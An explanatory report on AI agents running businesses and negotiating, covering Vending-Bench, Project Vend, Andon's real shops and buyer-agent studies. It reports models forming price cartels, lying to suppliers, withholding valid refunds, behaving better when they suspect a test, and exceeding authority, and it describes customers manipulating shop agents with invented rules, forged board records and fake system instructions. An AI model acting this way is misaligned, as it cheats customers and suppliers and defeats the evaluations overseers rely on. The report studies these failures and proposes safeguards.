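| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 won on low prices |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 joined some |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Fable 5 started all of them |
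| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 took part in every game |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

### Does misconduct grow with capability?

The early Claude results suggested that more capable models behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, refused to collude, saying that "ethics and integrity matter more" than short-term gains, while the stronger Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed cartels and deceived others.

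The pattern doesn't hold across the whole year. GPT-6 Sol lied, but GPT-6 Astra earned more and never did. Opus 5 formed cartels, but the later Opus 5.5 did not. An agent's conduct has varied more with its developer and model than with how much money it made, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

Part of Fable 5's record reflects how much it talked to its rivals. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and it tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of them. Those figures imply at least about 12 times as many attempts at coordination.

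Capability is also hard to judge here, because general ability doesn't translate directly into running a shop. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on a broad index of ability, but the model came 12th on Vending-Bench in November, with $9,628. Opus 4.8 did better when Andon lowered its reasoning effort. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory, and Andon suspects this made it forget more.

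Greater capability probably makes misconduct more effective. A supplier would struggle, for example, to spot a price list in which every item is 21% too low, because the prices are still consistent with each other.

### Does it pay?

Individual lies clearly saved the agents money in the simulation. Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can with its invented $1.00 quote, and Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier.

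Ignoring refunds paid much less. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. The difference is about $108 a game, or 1.5% of Opus 5's balance, and Sol still finished around $400 ahead of Opus 5.

Price agreements look even worse. From April to July, the heaviest user of them never won the Arena. This makes sense if customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, because a cartel that leaves out one rival then loses its customers to that rival. GPT-5.5 could stay out, charge slightly less than the agreed price and sell more at a good margin. Even a cartel that includes everyone can fail once a member undercuts the others by charging $2.14.

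On average, models that lied to suppliers didn't finish the solo runs with more money. Among the models in the first table with a stated balance, the six that lied averaged about $10,700 and the three that didn't averaged about $10,900. The models differ in many other ways, so these averages are weak evidence about the effect of lying. Astra, for example, might have made even more by lying.

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than honesty, although it is the case people are most likely to cite as proof that honesty is expensive. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of Coke high after sales had stopped, justifying this as "premium positioning". Honesty may have hurt it in negotiations with suppliers. Opus 4.7 bargained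 them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lying could explain some of that difference.

A fair test would run the same model twice, once with the usual prompt and once with a rule against false statements, and compare the balances. Even that would leave out much of the harm misconduct does to a real firm. The simulation ends after a year, nobody sues, and suppliers don't warn each other about dishonest customers. Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, then moved toward it anyway. A real firm would not think its agent had maximized profit by risking prosecution to save a few hundred dollars.

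### Models that know it is a simulation

The strongest reason for doubt is that the models often realize the business isn't real. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Bluffing in a game harms nobody, and a person playing Vending-Bench might well form a cartel too.

Awareness can also improve conduct. Opus 4.8 considered whether it would be reported for collusion, and sometimes declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules". Andon thinks it held back mainly to avoid the consequences, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. If so, Opus 4.8 might not hold back in a business where nobody was checking.

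Fable 5.2 showed this suspicion most strongly. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that it remembered details of the research paper on Vending-Bench, including that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and a customer's complaint as a possible test question. It was partly right, since Andon had built both events into the simulation. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and because it bargained poorly, it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon said that this caution explained only part of the poor result. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484.

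A small experiment outside Vending-Bench shows how much such suspicion can affect a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and the result is tentative, but it suggests that Fable 5.2's good behavior in a test it recognizes is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shop.

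Conversely, an agent running a real shop might wrongly decide that it was in a simulation and treat real customers as if they were simulated.

### Other objections

Most of the results rest on very few runs, usually five or six for each model operating alone and four to six Arena games. Andon's average for Opus 5 has a margin of plus or minus $2,094, so the model's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be chance. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between GPT-5.5, which never accepted a price agreement in June, and Opus 5, which took part in price agreements in every game.

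Critics also object that "do whatever it takes" is practically an invitation to cheat. In one round, the Arena prompt went further and threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview. Few firms would write such a prompt. But Astra made more money than any other model then on the list without lying, so the instruction allows misconduct but doesn't require it. Fish and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4 also suggest that wording matters, since ordinary business phrases were enough to change prices considerably.

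Agents could send complaints to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. We therefore can't use Vending-Bench to predict how agents behave under supervision that works. It is a better guide to how they behave in firms that let them report problems but ignore the reports.

Andon also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its main business is testing models for AI companies before release, and alarming stories advertise that service. But its clients include the companies it criticizes, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Andon publishes extracts from the models' emails and reasoning, which makes fabrication unlikely, but readers see only the examples it chose.

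### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic's own assessments have been more favorable. In July, within days of the Arena games in which Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the company said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model might deceive less across a broad range of tasks and still lie when it competes for money. A firm that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers should give more weight to the test that includes such negotiations.

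Petersson said Anthropic took the earlier results seriously and wanted to fix the problem. Opus 5.5 no longer formed cartels, which is consistent with that account but doesn't prove that Anthropic's training caused the change.

Anthropic also measures how often its models act on a belief that they are being tested. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company says little about whether this behavior makes the models look better or worse than they are.

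OpenAI's assessment of Astra agrees with Andon's. *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned, meaning that it best follows what people intend. In a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

### Putting the principal's other interests back

The problem in Vending-Bench is the objective, so better forecasts of drink sales wouldn't fix it. Price limits wouldn't either, because an agent can lie about what it paid for the last Coke and still sell the next one at a normal price.

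The simplest fix is to subtract every valid refund the agent leaves unpaid when calculating its profit. Ignoring the customer with the expired Snickers bar would then save the agent nothing. Someone other than the agent would have to decide which refunds were valid.

Prohibitions help too, but each one covers only what its author thought of. Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion while inventing prices for suppliers. TechRepublic recommends that firms explicitly ban false claims and price coordination, and have a person review supplier claims and refund denials above a set value. One machine produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages a year, or about 8 to 16 a day, which a manager could read, but nobody could read the messages from a thousand machines.

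Ordinary software could enforce some of these rules by blocking emails to competitors, paying refunds under $10 automatically and checking any price the agent claims to have paid against the firm's purchase records. That last check would have caught Opus 5.5's claim to have paid $1.00 for sodas, because the firm had just paid $1.35 for them.

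## Shops run by AI agents, and the customers who manipulate them

The agents in Vending-Bench often cheated their simulated customers, but in real shops it is mostly customers who have taken advantage of the agents, by persuading them to sell below cost or give stock away. Andon Labs has set up most of the known shops run by AI agents, starting in 2025 with a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

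### Project Vend

The first shop was the fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

Anthropic found that Claudius located unusual products quickly but priced them badly. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid. This purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth, and the shop lost money overall.

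Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that stocked it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

Customers could get discount codes by asking for them. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop using discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

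A discount for nearly everyone is a lower price, and a shop can afford it only if its margin is large enough. If an item costs the shop $10 and normally sells for $12, a 25% discount cuts the price to $9 and the shop loses $1 per sale. If the item normally sells for $20, the shop still makes $5 after the discount. Claudius often had not worked out whether a discounted sale would make or lose money.

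Andon had similar trouble elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none had made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Eventually it calculated that its orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, asked Andon for advice, and cancelled orders.

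A customer had earlier persuaded this agent to begin every message with scores for "trust" and "business". Andon thought the agent was trying to raise these scores instead of its profits. If so, the customer had changed the agent's objective without editing its instructions.

### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a more successful second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

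Anthropic had made several changes. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, and collect a customer's money before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to look up a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic considers this change one of the most effective. Claudius quoted higher prices and longer delivery times as a result, but both were more realistic.

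Anthropic didn't test the changes separately, so we can't say how much each one added to margins. Customers had also grown tired of asking for deals, which would have helped margins even without the changes. But requiring a check on costs is a plausible main cause of the improvement, because the biggest loss of the first phase came from quoting prices without checking costs.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Seymour set sales targets and prohibited margins below 50%, and Claudius needed Seymour's approval for financial decisions. The table shows what happened to concessions to customers.

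| Concession | Change after Seymour arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Seymour, the shop's chief executive, refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about 89% of them. Refunds also cost more than discounts. On a $20 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $5 and a full refund costs it $20, so one extra refund cancels out the savings from four avoided discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

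Seymour had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius. An employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. The agents were ready to guarantee 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds and pay the customer the difference if the market price rose above that. At 80 cents, they would have owed $60. They had taken the 65 cents from the middle of a range they found online, and would have offered it to someone who might have known more about onions than they did. Neither agent realized that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and they dropped the plan only when another employee told them. Seymour was also unreliable with figures. One of its messages to Claudius understated by $64 the sales still needed to reach a $15,000 target.

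A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. Their article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the next three weeks.

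The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few people used it, and refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a different kind of machine, from a country with different ideas about profit, and Claudius announced two hours of free snacks. Another told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing people's identities in the chat, which the journalist had invented, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away.

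Claudius started with $1,000 and ended more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

An approval step protects the principal only if the approver cares about the principal's money. In this version, the columnist writing the article had to approve every purchase, and had little reason to block one that would make a good story.

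The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour as chief executive, and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it rejected price cuts and unusual requests. Then a journalist posted forged company records in which a board suspended Seymour's authority and told the shop to stop charging. Claudius warned Seymour that the records looked fabricated, and Seymour asked for one of four named people to confirm them. That was sensible, although one of the four was apparently the editor who had invented the earlier rule. After discussing the records with Claudius, Seymour accepted them anyway, and everything was free again.

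The $80 limit was no use here because it applied to what the agent bought, and the losses came from what it charged.

These customers were unusually determined. Anthropic had invited them to break the system, they had hours to spend on it, and they did not risk being banned. Anthropic also said this Claudius had fewer safeguards than the Claude models it sells. But an online shop with a million visitors will have some who are just as determined, and they would be trying to get goods worth more than snacks.

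### Andon Market and the cost of a real shop

The office machines paid no rent and had no staff. In April 2026 Andon opened two businesses that had both.

Andon Market is a store in San Francisco. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that Andon's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to make a profit. Luna hired the staff, chose the stock and ordered far too many candles.

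About four months later, just under $62,000 was left, according to Schäfer's September report *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which cites Der Spiegel. Luna had sold 800 items for about $25,000 and used about $26,000 of computing from Anthropic. On average, each item sold for about $31 and used about $32.50 of computing.

These figures probably understate the loss. If the account fell by $38,000 while $25,000 came in, Luna spent $63,000. Four months' rent and the AI bill add up to $56,000, which leaves $7,000 for stock, renovation and two full-time workers. That is too little, so Andon must have paid some of the costs from outside the account.

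Luna made pricing errors. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb when the label underneath listed the price as $25. But correct prices would not have made the store profitable. If the goods cost half of what they sold for, the store made $12,500 on its sales in four months, which was $43,500 less than it needed for rent and AI, not counting wages. The table shows how much different improvements would have helped.

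| Change | Gain over four months |
|---|---|
| Prices 10% higher, with no lost sales | $2,500 |
| Twice as many sales at the same prices | $12,500 |
| AI costs cut in half | $13,000 |
| No rent | $30,000 |

The main problems were too few customers and high fixed costs. The AI bill was partly a fixed cost, because Luna had instructions to work around the clock, whether or not anyone came in. Andon also chose to rent in an expensive neighborhood, and its lease commits it to $270,000 over three years, far more than Luna's whole budget. Nobody has tried the same store with a human manager, who might have lost money as well.

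Bad prices may have kept some customers away, so the separation isn't perfect. Luna originally wanted no price tags and expected customers to ask for each price over a telephone in the store. The staff overrode this and labeled the goods to keep the store running, although Luna still decided the prices. Price tags also protect a seller like Luna, since a customer who has to ask for a price gets a chance to argue about it.

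### The Stockholm café and fifteen online businesses

Andon's other new business was a café in Stockholm, run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. By May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. It sometimes bought too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to stop serving sandwiches.

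An Andon employee blamed the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. When old orders dropped out of that text, Mona forgot placing them. Luna had a similar problem in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the staff policy it had written.

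ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Andon later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. The café still wasn't profitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and AI costs that often matched or exceeded the day's sales. At $8 each, ten purchases would bring in $80, which wouldn't pay a barista for the day. A model that ordered the right amount of bread would waste less money, but the café would still need more customers.

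Demand was even weaker in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which AI models think up their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. The 15 businesses it lists include a translation service and a printer of funeral programs. Ten of them sold nothing, and the other five made 12 sales between them. All 15 lost money, for a total of $2,742. A business with no sales had the smallest loss, $18, and one with two sales had the largest, $503, so the losses mostly reflect how much each business spent. The sales figures can't show whether the prices were too high, because potential customers may not have known the businesses existed.

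The vending machines did better than the store and the café. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon, reports that the best models could run the machines at a profit by the end of 2025. It attributes the losses at the store and the café to rent and wages, and says Andon expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve. That may happen, but better models can do little to reduce the rent.

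### Why agents give in

Claudius had no sensors in the newsroom's machine and no access to the newspaper's records. Nearly everything it knew about the shop came to it as text, much of it from people who wanted free snacks. It could not easily check a claim that the company had abolished prices, which a human shop assistant could do by calling the manager.

Most claims people make at work are true, so believing them is usually reasonable. But the customers who tell a shop about a surprising new discount rule are mostly those who benefit from it, so they have more reason to make things up. This is a kind of adverse selection. An agent that can't check such a claim has to guess, and a model trained to be helpful tends to guess in the customer's favor. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of Claudius's bad deals.

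Customers can also keep trying. Suppose an agent correctly refuses 99% of dishonest requests. The chance that it refuses 140 in a row is

0.99^140 ≈ 24%

If 70 people make ten attempts each, the chance that all 700 attempts fail is less than one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of refusing them all, the agent would have to give in no more than about once in 14,000 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that has seen through a trick once may recognize it the next time, which helps the shop. But customers also learn which arguments work, and a long conversation can weaken the agent's original instructions. Anthropic and Andon thought the growing number of messages may have had this effect in the newsroom. A single success can also be very expensive because a price cut can apply to every customer, as it did when one journalist got the prices cut to zero.

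### Drivers who log off together

People manipulated pricing software long before customers could talk to it. Online shoppers leave goods in their baskets and wait for the store to email them a discount. In 2019 Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA that they switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software raised fares in response to the apparent shortage of drivers, and the drivers then logged back on.

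Suppose the software multiplies the normal fare by the number of ride requests divided by the number of available drivers, with a minimum multiplier of 1. With 60 requests and 60 drivers, a $20 ride costs $20. If 20 drivers log off, the multiplier rises to 60/40 = 1.5 and the ride costs $30. If just one driver logs off, the multiplier rises to 60/59 and the ride costs only about $20.34. The drivers therefore had to cooperate, and each had to trust the others not to stay online and take the first passengers.

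The drivers were exploiting the same weakness as the journalists. The software treated logging off as evidence of a shortage, and the drivers who supplied that evidence profited from the result. But they could influence only one number, and the platform could protect it by, for example, still counting drivers who had logged off nearby in the last ten minutes. A single customer can manipulate a language model, and can try any argument they can put into words, so its owner can't list all the inputs to guard against.

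### What worked

The most reliable protection so far has been to prevent the agent from taking some actions on its own. In one of Andon's offices, people created Slack profiles identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only names, so it couldn't tell the fake profiles from the real one. Nobody got a MacBook, because a person still had to approve the final purchase. Showing the agent each user's account number would have prevented the impersonation.

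Reminders also helped. Andon Labs found that an agent became more careful when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded it of its profit goal and asked whether its plans were feasible. But this safeguard is unreliable because it depends on someone noticing the problem in time.

A price floor in the checkout software would have been a simple defense against the zero prices in the newsroom, just as hard limits in trading work best in software that the trader can't change. Seymour's ban on margins below 50% was only an instruction, which another message could override. Limits would also have to cover refunds and credits, because Seymour approved more of them while cutting discounts. A shop could cap what customers can talk its agent into giving away by setting one weekly budget, perhaps 3% of sales, for discounts, gifts, credits and optional refunds.

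A supervising agent would be more useful if it had information that customers couldn't fabricate. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and got most of its information about customers from Claudius, so it had little basis for disagreeing. An agent with access to the real list of company directors could have rejected the forged records without judging how convincing they were.

Andon also uses agents that have no authority over the shop and only look for misconduct. To save money, Andon has them read short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often can't tell whether a statement is true. A reasoning model goes through longer stretches afterward. It can find a bad deal, but usually only after the agent running the shop has made it.

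### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models probably resist persuasion better, although the evidence from real shops is limited. In the newsroom, Sonnet 4.5 recognized that the records were probably forged, while Sonnet 3.7 had accepted an invented rule. But the Sonnet 4.5 version also had a supervisor and different instructions, and it eventually gave in. The shops in San Francisco and Stockholm have run on later models, but their published losses come mostly from rent, wages, AI costs and unwanted stock, so they are little help in judging how well the agents resist persuasion.

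Today's leading models are much more capable than any in the office trials. They would be very unlikely to sell a Cybertruck for $1, and they can remember more of what they have ordered and promised. But greater capability helps less against a well-made forgery if the agent has nothing to compare it with. Customers also have better AI, which can produce convincing board minutes in seconds.

An agent can also become too suspicious. In Vending-Bench, Opus 5 paid almost no refunds, and some of the customers it ignored had valid complaints. A test of resistance to manipulation should therefore include honest customers and count how many the agent turns away.

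Andon could run such a test with its "digital clones", which ZenML describes as simulated copies of a real business at a particular moment. Andon could copy a shop just before a customer presents a forged document, give the copy to several models, and then repeat the test with a genuine document.

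## AI agents that negotiate and buy for people

Shop agents such as Claudius lost money to people who haggled with them. When customers use agents too, two language models negotiate the price, and the result depends partly on which side has the better model.

### A market in which only agents traded

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals over Slack, and nobody could approve a purchase or step in.

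The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterward, the employees met and exchanged the real goods, which included 19 ping-pong balls. One man received the same model of snowboard he already owned. He would probably have caught the mistake if his agent had asked him first.

Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market with the same people and goods, but no goods changed hands in them. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

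One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Most gaps were smaller. Among the 161 items that sold in more than one market, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku.

Anthropic also reports a larger gap, with Opus sellers getting an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different goods, so the $2.45 is a better measure of what a weak agent costs a buyer. Even that could be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding bargains.

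### What the price gap means for a buyer

The example is an item that sells for $20, about the average price in the experiment, when both agents run on Opus. The table applies the two estimates to each pairing, on the assumption that they can be added together.

| | Opus sells | Haiku sells |
|---|---|---|
| Opus buys | $20.00 | $17.32 |
| Haiku buys | $22.45 | $19.77 |

Suppose the buyer would have paid up to $25. The buyer comes out $5 ahead with Opus but only $2.55 ahead with Haiku, so a 12% higher price removes about half of the benefit. The purchase through Haiku is still worthwhile, and its $22.45 price looks ordinary.

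Two Haiku agents reach nearly the same price as two Opus agents, so the price barely changes if both sides pay for the better model. But if only one side does, the other risks getting a worse price.

The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This is weak evidence that people can't tell, because a survey of 28 people would usually miss a real preference of that size. An ordinary shopper would probably have a harder time noticing, because the survey showed people their results from all four markets and a shopper sees only one. The average participant also bought fewer than three items, while Anthropic needed 782 deals to measure the $2.45 difference.

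Asking for a tougher agent didn't help. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and buyers who wanted it didn't pay less.

### Agents that overspend

Project Deal involved cheap goods and two models from one company. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses with nine models. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer made the first offer, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

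| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The models went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so this failure affected buyers with less money. With the largest budget, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite being instructed not to unless necessary.

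Agents also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between budgets. Part of this is unavoidable, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget. It would be safer to give the agent a target price and have the payment software enforce the real maximum.

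Stronger models got better prices. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the average discount was 6.1%. GPT-3.5 got 3.0% as a buyer and gave away 17.4% as a seller. On a Toyota Camry listed at $26,995, one of the products in the study, a buyer using GPT-3.5 would pay about $840 more than one using DeepSeek-R1. A dealer using GPT-3.5 would receive about $3,030 less, which is four-fifths of the margin DeepSeek-R1 would have earned at the estimated cost of $21,596. So a merchant with an outdated agent can lose more per sale than a shopper can. But the shopper is less likely to notice, because someone who buys one car has nothing to compare the price with, while a merchant with thousands of sales will see its margins fall.

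### Do newer models still fail?

The best models now rarely break the limits they are given. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GPT-5.4 never went over budget when it reasoned at length. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. Twelve never agreed to a deal, and the other did in 0.17% of cases. Weaker models still need protection. Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* and found that one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of cases with the weakest tier of models, 0.6% with the middle tier and none with the strongest.

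Staying within budget is much easier than getting a good price. Liu and colleagues measured the share of the bargaining room that the buyer kept:

share = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

The table converts the average shares on completed deals into prices, assuming a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30. The trained model is a small version of Qwen3 that was rewarded during practice bargaining for each dollar it saved.

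| Buyer | Seller: small Qwen3 | Seller: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $41.24 | $46.36 |
| Small Qwen3 before training | $45.22 | $49.22 |
| Small Qwen3 after training | $33.23 | $41.84 |

A small model with the right practice therefore beat a much stronger general one, though it also walked away from more deals with GPT-5.4. This could help shoppers if a cheap specialist serves them as well as an expensive model. But merchants can train specialists too, and can spread the cost over more sales.

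Untrained agents often give too much weight to the opening offer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side valued but rarely got anything in return for providing it, so the final terms depended heavily on the opening terms. In one transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent dealt only with the buyer who opened at $10.50, because the other two had opened slightly lower, and it captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, the agent quoted all three buyers the list price of $34.99, found out which one could pay, and sold for $32.50.

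More capable models also don't always get better deals. Liang and Xu found that when models bargained with others from the same company, buyers kept 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Against other companies' models, Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller. A firm that picks its agent from a general ranking could therefore end up with a capable model that sells too cheaply.

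Instructions mattered more in their experiments than in Project Deal. The level of patience set in the agents' prompts had the largest influence on how the two sides divided the gains. One likely reason is that patience was a number that both agents had and could use to calculate an acceptable offer, while "negotiate hard" mostly changes an agent's tone.

All these models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and the best current ones probably bargain better. That helps a buyer only if the seller's agent hasn't improved as much.

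### Taking the first offer

An agent also has to choose whom to buy from. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted certain dishes from a restaurant with a particular amenity, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged some of them to ask about prices and amenities, received proposals and paid for one.

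The customer's score was the meal's value minus its price. A suitable meal was worth twice the average price, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. If the average price was $20, a customer who paid $20 gained $20 from a suitable meal and lost $20 on an unsuitable one.

When agents received three proposals, they chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results mattered much less, at least for the leading models.

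An agent loses nothing by taking the first of three proposals if all three are equally good. But if three suitable restaurants each quote a random price between $16 and $24, the first quote averages $20 and the lowest $18, so an agent that doesn't compare them overpays by 11% on average. The effect on sellers could be worse, because a restaurant would gain more by replying a second sooner than by cutting its prices.

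Longer search results made the choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test understates what it could do. Bansal and colleagues suspect that unsuitable restaurants replied early and the agents accepted their proposals. Ordinary software could prevent many of these poor choices by holding the payment until several proposals had arrived and rejecting any that lacked a required feature.

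Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. A shopper can't easily tell whether a shopping app uses an agent that resists manipulation.

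### When everyone has a separate agent

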